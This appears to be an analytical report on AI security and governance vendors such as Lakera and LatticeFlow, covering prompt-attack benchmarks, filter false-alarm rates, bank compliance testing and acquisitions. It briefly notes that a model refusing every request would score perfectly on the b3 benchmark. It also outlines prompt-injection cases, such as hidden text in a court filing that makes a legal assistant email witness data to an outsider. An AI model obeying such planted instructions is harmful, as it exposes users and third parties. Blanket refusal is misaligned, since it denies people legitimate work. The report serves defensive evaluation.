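The experiment tested only one kind of attack, extracting a password, on models from 2024 or earlier. Players who got bored and left count as failed attackers, so the failure rates probably overstate how well the defences would do against someone with a real motive. The researchers put more work into the long instruction than into the model that checks answers, and they warn against using the results to rank types of defence. The broader findings, that different defences catch different attacks and that security can make an application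 worse for its users, seem more likely to carry over to other applications.

### Testing models inside AI agents

Lakera's chief scientist, Mateo Rojas-Carulla, recalled in GamesBeat's *Lakera launches hacking sim Gandalf* that players had told the company Gandalf was "maybe not realistic enough". The follow-up game, Agent Breaker, has ten invented applications based on AI agents. In one, a legal assistant reads a court filing in which the attacker has hidden text meant to make the assistant email protected witness information to an outsider. Others include a travel planner, a code reviewer and a shopping assistant.

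Lakera and the UK AI Security Institute used attacks from a closed trial of this game to build a benchmark called b3, first released in October 2025. It tests the language model at the centre of an agent rather than the whole agent. Each test freezes the agent at one step and includes all the text the model would see at that point, the place where the attacker can insert an attack, and a rule for scoring the result. This works because the model keeps no memory between calls, so everything that influences its next action is in that text.

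The trial had 947 players, who produced 194,331 different attacks, 10,935 of them successful. Bazinska and colleagues reran the successful ones on all seven models used in the game and kept the seven strongest for each application at each of three defence levels, 210 in total. The levels were a basic system prompt, a stricter one, and the basic one with the same model also judging its own output. The researchers published weaker attacks but withheld the best, partly to prevent misuse and partly so that developers couldn't train their models to pass the test.

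The paper has since been updated with newer models and now covers 34. Each model receives 21 attacks per application at every defence level, each run five times, for a total of 3,150 attempts. The vulnerability score is the average success of these attempts, from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best. With reasoning switched on, meaning that the model works through intermediate steps before answering, Grok 4 scored 0.20, GPT-5 0.28 and Qwen3-32B 0.59. All of these models are now about a year old or more.

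Reasoning made most models safer, except the smallest ones. Larger models were not generally safer than smaller ones from the same family. More capable models tended to do better, but the two most capable in the study ranked only 8th and 14th. Closed models beat open ones overall, though the comparison isn't quite fair, because companies often run their own filters around closed models and the open models tested had none.

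The ranking stayed fairly similar when the researchers adapted the attacks to ten new applications, with a rank correlation of 0.75 (1 would mean an identical order). A bigger weakness is that b3 measures only security, not the usefulness that may be traded away for it. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score, so developers need to check separately that a model can still do its job. The benchmark also leaves out external filters, so its scores don't measure how well Lakera's own product works.

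### Lakera's filter and its independent tests

Developers of filters such as Lakera Guard need many examples of attacks, and Gandalf supplies labelled ones. A reader commenting on Schneier's *Practice Your Security Prompting Skills* (2023) quoted the game's disclaimer that Lakera may use fully anonymised input to improve Gandalf and for its work on AI safety. This wording is broad enough to cover training a filter, but it doesn't specify how much of the filter's training data comes from the game or how Lakera selects it.

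A filter also has to learn what harmless messages look like. Gandalf provides few examples of these because everyone who plays it is an attacker, so Lakera has to get them elsewhere. In independent tests, Lakera's filter has done worst on false alarms.

Li and Liu (2024) tested Lakera Guard in *InjecGuard*, which also presented their own rival filter. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) tested whether Lakera Guard recognised harmful requests, both plain and disguised as jailbreaks. The French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA ran that study and took part in a larger one, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), which covered 33 systems and used Lakera Guard's default settings.

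| Test | What the filter had to catch | Caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Liu, 2024 | Prompt attacks | 53.2% | 9.1% |
| Mariaccia and colleagues, 2025 | Plain harmful requests | 66.5% | 10.1% overall |
| Mariaccia and colleagues, 2025 | Disguised harmful requests | 77.8% | 10.1% overall |
| Waibl and colleagues, 2026 | Prompt attacks | 95.6% | 14.4% |
| Waibl and colleagues, 2026 | Jailbreaks | 95.3% | 81.9% |
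| Waibl and colleagues, 2026 | Plain harmful requests | 89.6% | 20.3% |

The study's summary table swaps the two detection rates from 2025. The table here follows the study's breakdown by type of harm, which averages 66.5% for plain requests. The studies used different prompts, which may account for part of the rise in detection since 2024.

The 81.9% is so high partly because of how Waibl and colleagues defined a false alarm. They wrapped harmless questions in the kind of text that people use for jailbreaks, and counted a false alarm whenever the filter blocked one. Many companies would be happy to block such messages, since few ordinary customers write that way. The 20.3% is harder to excuse because it comes from 300 plainly harmless requests. None of the other 23 systems in that test wrongly blocked more than 2.3% of them.

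Lakera Guard detected the highest share of prompt attacks among the 19 systems tested. PIGuard, a filter developers can run on their own machines, caught slightly fewer (92.1%) but wrongly blocked only 0.3% of harmless prompts. If each prompt is treated as a session, PIGuard would be the better choice by the Gandalf paper's formula unless the developer put almost all the weight on security (λ below about 0.2). General-purpose language models caught at most 69.2%, though the researchers had asked them to look for harmful requests rather than prompt attacks.

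These results are far from the 0.16% false alarm rate that Lakera's investors at Citi Ventures quoted. At ten million requests a year, a filter with a 14.4% rate would block about 1.4 million harmless requests instead of 16,000. A customer's real traffic may well set off fewer alarms than the test prompts did, and customers can change the default settings. They would still be wise to test the filter on their own messages before letting it block anything.

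The 2026 study tested single prompts, not long conversations, agents or real traffic. Determined attackers can still defeat filters of this kind.

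## How governance software and AI security are sold, and who owns the firms

COMPL-AI and Gandalf are free, so the companies behind them must earn money from other products and services. LatticeFlow sells software and testing to organisations that must account for their AI. It has private investors and has also received Swiss public money. Check Point now owns Lakera's filter and sells it alongside many other products.

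### How LatticeFlow turned its tests into a platform

In 2024, the Swiss innovation agency Innosuisse gave LatticeFlow about $3 million to build a platform that combines governance work with technical tests. According to Greater Zurich Area, the region's investment promotion agency, LatticeFlow had by then raised more than $17 million from investors in Europe and the United States. It had also partnered with the consulting firm KPMG, and its customers included the US Army and Siemens Mobility.

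In January 2026, LatticeFlow bought AI Sonar, a Dublin company whose software looks for "shadow AI", which people in an organisation use without its knowledge and which it therefore can't test. LatticeFlow AI (2026) announced the purchase in Davos during the World Economic Forum but didn't give a price. AI Sonar's engineers joined LatticeFlow, and the former technology chief of CloudSphere, AI Sonar's parent company, took charge of the combined engineering group. LatticeFlow has since announced a partnership with SAP, the German business software company. It also runs AI Atlas, a registry that links more than 20 frameworks (laws, standards and lists of risks) to tests.

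AI Sonar now does the platform's first step, scanning the customer's cloud services and machines for AI systems. Once the customer has chosen a framework for each system, the software can run the linked tests on the customer's own machines, which matters to a bank that doesn't want client data to leave its premises. The platform stores the results in its catalogue, and the customer repeats the tests as the system changes.

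Scanning and testing are the easiest steps to automate. Software can find a chatbot in the human resources department, but a person still has to decide how much harm it could do and how good its answers need to be.

### What FINMA expects of banks

Swiss banks are an obvious market for such a platform because FINMA already asks them about AI. In December 2024, it published a seven-page guidance document on the measures it looks for. In it, FINMA (2024) reported that most financial institutions were still at an early stage with AI and still setting up their controls. Goldblum's *FINMA AI Guidance* (2026) notes that the guidance was still non-binding in July 2026, though it shapes how supervisors judge an institution. The general rules behind it on governance and risk management do bind banks, and they cover AI like any other source of risk.

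FINMA adjusts its expectations to the size of the institution and to how much depends on the application. FINMA's *Governance and risk management when using artificial intelligence* (2024) has seven areas. In February 2026, LatticeFlow and Unique AI, a Swiss company that sells AI agents to banks, published a "blueprint" for turning the guidance into tests. It covers only some of these areas:

| Area | What FINMA looks for | Does the blueprint test it? |
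|---|---|---|
| Governance | Clear responsibilities, requirements for testing, staff training | No |
| Inventory and risk classification | A complete list of AI applications, sorted by risk | No |
| Data quality | Internal rules that keep data complete and correct | No |
| Tests and ongoing monitoring | Tests of accuracy, robustness and stability, with indicators set in advance | Yes, but without thresholds |
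| Documentation | Purpose, data, choice of model, limitations and fallback solutions | Partly |
| Explainability | Results that the institution can understand, reproduce and justify | Yes |
| Independent review | An objective opinion, separate from development | No |

FINMA found that institutions paid most attention to data protection and less to whether a model was correct or robust. Some had trouble telling whether software they had bought contained AI. Both findings help LatticeFlow's sales pitch, since the company sells tests of correctness and a tool for finding AI.

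LatticeFlow justified the AI Sonar purchase by describing a shift from a handful of AI deployments to "hundreds of thousands", but FINMA's survey of around 400 institutions, published in April 2025, found much smaller numbers. Mondaq reports that about half were using AI, and that respondents had on average five applications in use and nine in development. The numbers have probably grown since, and the survey can't have counted applications that the banks didn't know about. But a bank can track 14 applications in a spreadsheet, so many smaller institutions may not need a platform yet.

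AI agents strengthen the case for one. In FINMA's latest annual risk report, Marianne Bourgoz, who heads its integrated risk expertise division, warned that agents could access sensitive data and business processes and carry out tasks themselves, which gives attackers new ways in. Inside IT's *Finma warnt den Finanzplatz vor KI-Risiken* (2026) covered the report on 2 December.

### From FINMA's guidance to a test question

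The blueprint applies FINMA's guidance to one product, Unique AI's Investment Insights Agent. Bank advisers use ordinary language to ask it about stocks and funds. The agent searches the bank's fact sheets, explains why an investment might suit a client and drafts an email to the client.

FINMA expects institutions to test whether an AI application is accurate. FINMA also looks at whether specialists supplied questions with expected answers, and whether the institution decided in advance how to measure success. LatticeFlow AI's *Investment Insights Agent* (2026) places this expectation under the principle of testing and monitoring, and identifies the risk as inadequate testing and validation. Accuracy is one of the checks for that risk.

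To run the checks, LatticeFlow's team connected to the agent through interfaces open to any customer. They could see the agent's answers, the passages it cited and the documents it searched. The questions came in seven types. The easier ones asked for a single fact from a text or table, and the harder ones asked about particular years or required several documents. LatticeFlow can write questions by hand or generate them from the documents. A bank that relied only on generated questions would miss the specialists' input that FINMA looks for.

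LatticeFlow then breaks each answer into claims, single statements that can be true or false. One of its examples compares the return on equity (profit as a share of shareholders' capital) of Microsoft and the Swiss engineering company ABB. The correct answer contains three claims: Microsoft's return is 38.8%, ABB's is 28.6%, and Microsoft's is higher.

Suppose the agent replies only that Microsoft's return is higher, at 38.8%. This answer is incomplete because it supports only two of the three claims in the correct answer. It contains no mistakes, because the correct answer supports everything in it. A third check compares the agent's claims with the passages it cited and catches made-up figures. A bank can count the supported claims over many questions to get a score, then compare that score across versions of the agent.

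The bank must then decide what score is good enough. FINMA looks for thresholds or other ways of checking quality, but LatticeFlow left them out because they depend on how much risk each bank accepts and what other controls it has. That's reasonable, since an adviser who checks every figure can tolerate more errors than one who forwards the agent's emails without reading them. Banks must also repeat the tests on their own documents, because the agent's performance depends on the data.

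The published result is four marks of "COMPLY", one for each risk. Each mark means that the agent's capabilities, performance, documentation and design allow a bank using it to comply, not that any bank does comply. No scores or thresholds are published, so a reader can't tell whether the agent got 99% of its claims right or 80%.

Some of LatticeFlow's checks also require less than FINMA expects. FINMA wants institutions to study cases where staff ignored or changed the AI's output, because these can reveal weaknesses. LatticeFlow checks whether the agent can record such cases, but the bank still has to analyse them.

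There is no sign that FINMA has endorsed the blueprint. "FINMA-aligned" is LatticeFlow and Unique AI's own description, and LatticeFlow AI's *First FINMA-Aligned Technical Blueprint Sets a New Standard to Govern Agentic AI* (2026) quotes only executives of the two companies. The announcement names Pictet, Julius Baer and BNP Paribas among the institutions that use Unique AI's technology and "can now apply" the blueprint, but it gives no example of a bank that has done so.

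LatticeFlow states that its assessment is not a certification, but Unique AI is less careful in its marketing. It promises banks documentation that is "audit-ready, not interpretation-based", but turning FINMA's general expectation of accuracy into a question about Microsoft required interpretation. Unique AI also calls itself "fully compliant with the most recent FINMA regulations and standards". LatticeFlow points out in its assessment that FINMA places obligations only on the financial institutions that use AI, so a supplier's claim to comply with them means little.

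### The political bias benchmark

LatticeFlow also uses benchmarks to draw attention to new risks. On 16 September 2026 it announced one for political bias in AI models, in *Political Bias Grows as the Adoption of Chinese AI Models Accelerates* (2026). The company called it the first independent framework for measuring such bias and said it provides the evidence needed to assess and reduce a growing risk.

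The headline could mean that models have become more biased or that more people are using biased ones. To check whether models have become more biased, an outsider would need the questions, the scoring rule, and scores for older and newer models on the same questions. To check whether more people are using biased models, they would also need to know how many people use each model. The claim to be first is doubtful, since academics have measured political bias in language models for years.

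Lim and Rottger (2026) built a set of 36,000 prompts to test how American and Chinese models write about 60 political issues in both countries' languages. On issues related to China, especially sovereignty and human rights, the language of the prompt affected bias more than the model's country of origin did. Origin was the better predictor on American governance and foreign policy. A test in one language could therefore miss much of the bias, or make an effect of the language look like a property of the model.

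A month after LatticeFlow's announcement, the testing company Vals AI published its own study, *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026). Vals AI asked models hundreds of open-ended questions in several languages, varying the information given about the user, and scored each model from −1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most). The results were mixed. One Chinese model, GLM-5.3 Flash, answered a question about whether China violates human rights with a plain "Yes". The scoring involves a political judgement, because an answer can count as pro-China if it agrees with an official position or describes the government positively from a Western liberal-democratic point of view. Ozerov states this definition, so readers who disagree with it can see where their own scores would differ.

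### Lakera's sale to Check Point

Check Point (2025) announced on 16 September 2025 that it had agreed to buy Lakera and expected to complete the purchase by the end of the year. The companies didn't disclose the price. Ynetnews' *Check Point acquires Lakera for $300 million to bolster AI security features* reported an estimate of $300 million for a company of about 70 people, and said Check Point had looked at more than 20 startups before choosing Lakera. Lakera's Zurich headquarters would become Check Point's research and development centre for AI security, alongside its existing centre in Tel Aviv.

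Check Point already sold protection for networks, cloud services and staff use of AI tools. Lakera added protection for applications that companies build on language models. Besides its filter, Lakera Guard, it sold Lakera Red, which attacks a customer's system before launch. In Check Point's 2026 range, the filter is called AI Guardrails and Lakera Red is called AI Red Teaming. AI Guardrails is apparently part of a wider product called AI Agent Security. Check Point has also put the new names into its online copy of the 2025 announcement. Researchers published their independent tests under the name Lakera Guard, so buyers looking for those results will need the old name.

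The announcement advertised detection rates above 98%, false alarms below 0.5% and a delay of less than 50 milliseconds, but included no data or test conditions. The independent 2026 study found a slightly lower detection rate for prompt attacks and far more false alarms.

### Which products larger companies will absorb

Several security companies made similar purchases around the same time. Cato Networks bought Aim, SentinelOne bought Prompt Security, Tenable bought Apex, and Snyk bought Invariant Labs, another Zurich company. The buyers already had sales teams and thousands of customers, which a startup would need years to build.

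Zorz (2026) interviewed Jonathan Care, an analyst at the research firm KuppingerCole, for *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms*. Care predicted that scanning models for flaws, listing the components of AI systems and most "AI security posture management" (keeping track of an organisation's AI systems and their weaknesses) would become features of larger platforms. He said separate products for detecting prompt attacks were "on borrowed time" because gateways and the model developers' own guardrails would take over the job.

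Care based this on the market for fraud detection. Suppliers first sold separate tools, such as one to recognise a customer's device and another to apply rules. A lasting market formed only when buyers wanted to combine these signals and make a decision at the moment of payment. For AI, Care expects the lasting product to be the one that decides what an agent may do, and on whose behalf, while the agent is working. The purchases of 2026 partly fit this view. Cisco bought Astrix, 1Password bought Apono and Check Point moved to buy Cyata, all to manage the identities of agents and machines.

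If Care is right, Lakera sold at a good time. A filter that only recognises prompt attacks would have had to compete with free guardrails from model developers, but as part of Check Point it can be combined with information about who is using an agent and what the agent is allowed to access. The forecast is less favourable for LatticeFlow, since AI Sonar's catalogue overlaps with posture management. LatticeFlow's tests may remain a separate product for longer, because a compliance department has reason to prefer evidence from a company that didn't also supply the model or the security software. This is one analyst's forecast, and companies can keep selling separate products for years after a larger rival adds the same feature.

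Consolidation also poses a risk to banks. Bourgoz warned that when many institutions share the same IT and AI services, an incident at one important supplier can quickly affect several of them.

### When the tester also sells the test

LatticeFlow and Lakera both gain when a test makes the danger look large and their product look like the solution. LatticeFlow helped write COMPL-AI, used its scores to announce that leading models fell short of legal requirements, and sells testing to companies worried about meeting those requirements. Lakera used Gandalf to show the public how easily people could get a language model to reveal a secret, and sold a filter against such attacks.

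The bank blueprint has a more direct conflict, because the supplier whose product LatticeFlow assessed is also a partner in the project. LatticeFlow describes the assessment as independent and third-party, but the launch announcement describes the blueprint as a joint initiative. LatticeFlow's *Turning AI Governance Principles into Evidence for Agentic AI in Banking* is labelled a "Customer Story" on the company's website. Companies also pay their financial auditors, but those auditors follow standards written by others and answer to their own supervisor. LatticeFlow designed the test, ran it and used the result in its marketing.

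Under the guidance, FINMA looks at whether a bank has obtained an "objective, informed and unbiased opinion" on important applications, separate from development. LatticeFlow didn't build the agent and is well informed, but a bank would be unwise to treat an assessment that its supplier helped to publish as its own independent review.

The companies respond to such doubts by saying that other people can check their work, using open code, published data and tests that anyone can repeat. How convincing this is depends on the product.

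COMPL-AI is the easiest to check from outside. Anyone can download the code, run it on an open model and compare the results, and the paper shows which tests failed to distinguish between models. Outsiders can also dispute the choice of benchmarks, since the researchers published their reasons for it. Rerunning the code can confirm the scores but not what they mean legally.

Lakera published the 279,675 prompts from its 2024 Gandalf experiment, so other researchers can recalculate the results or try the attacks on their own defences. Check Point advertises more than 80 million attack patterns from the game. If a pattern is roughly one prompt, about 0.35% of them are public. Lakera has good reasons to keep the rest private, because attackers could use them and competitors could train on them, but this means outsiders can't check what the larger collection adds.

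The filter is closed, but outsiders can send it prompts and count its mistakes, which is how researchers found the high false alarm rate. Lakera advertises defences that change in real time, so a result from last spring may not describe the filter a customer buys today, and nobody can test the old version.

The blueprint is repeatable mainly by Unique AI's customers. LatticeFlow used only public interfaces and named the exact software version, so a bank with access to the agent could build a similar test, but it couldn't confirm LatticeFlow's result without the questions and scores. Everyone else can check only the reasoning from FINMA's principles to the tests.

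The governance platform is the hardest to check from outside, because the evidence in it belongs to the customer and is often confidential. A bank's auditors or FINMA can ask to see that evidence. They would learn more from it if the bank's own specialists had written some of the questions and set the thresholds before seeing any results.
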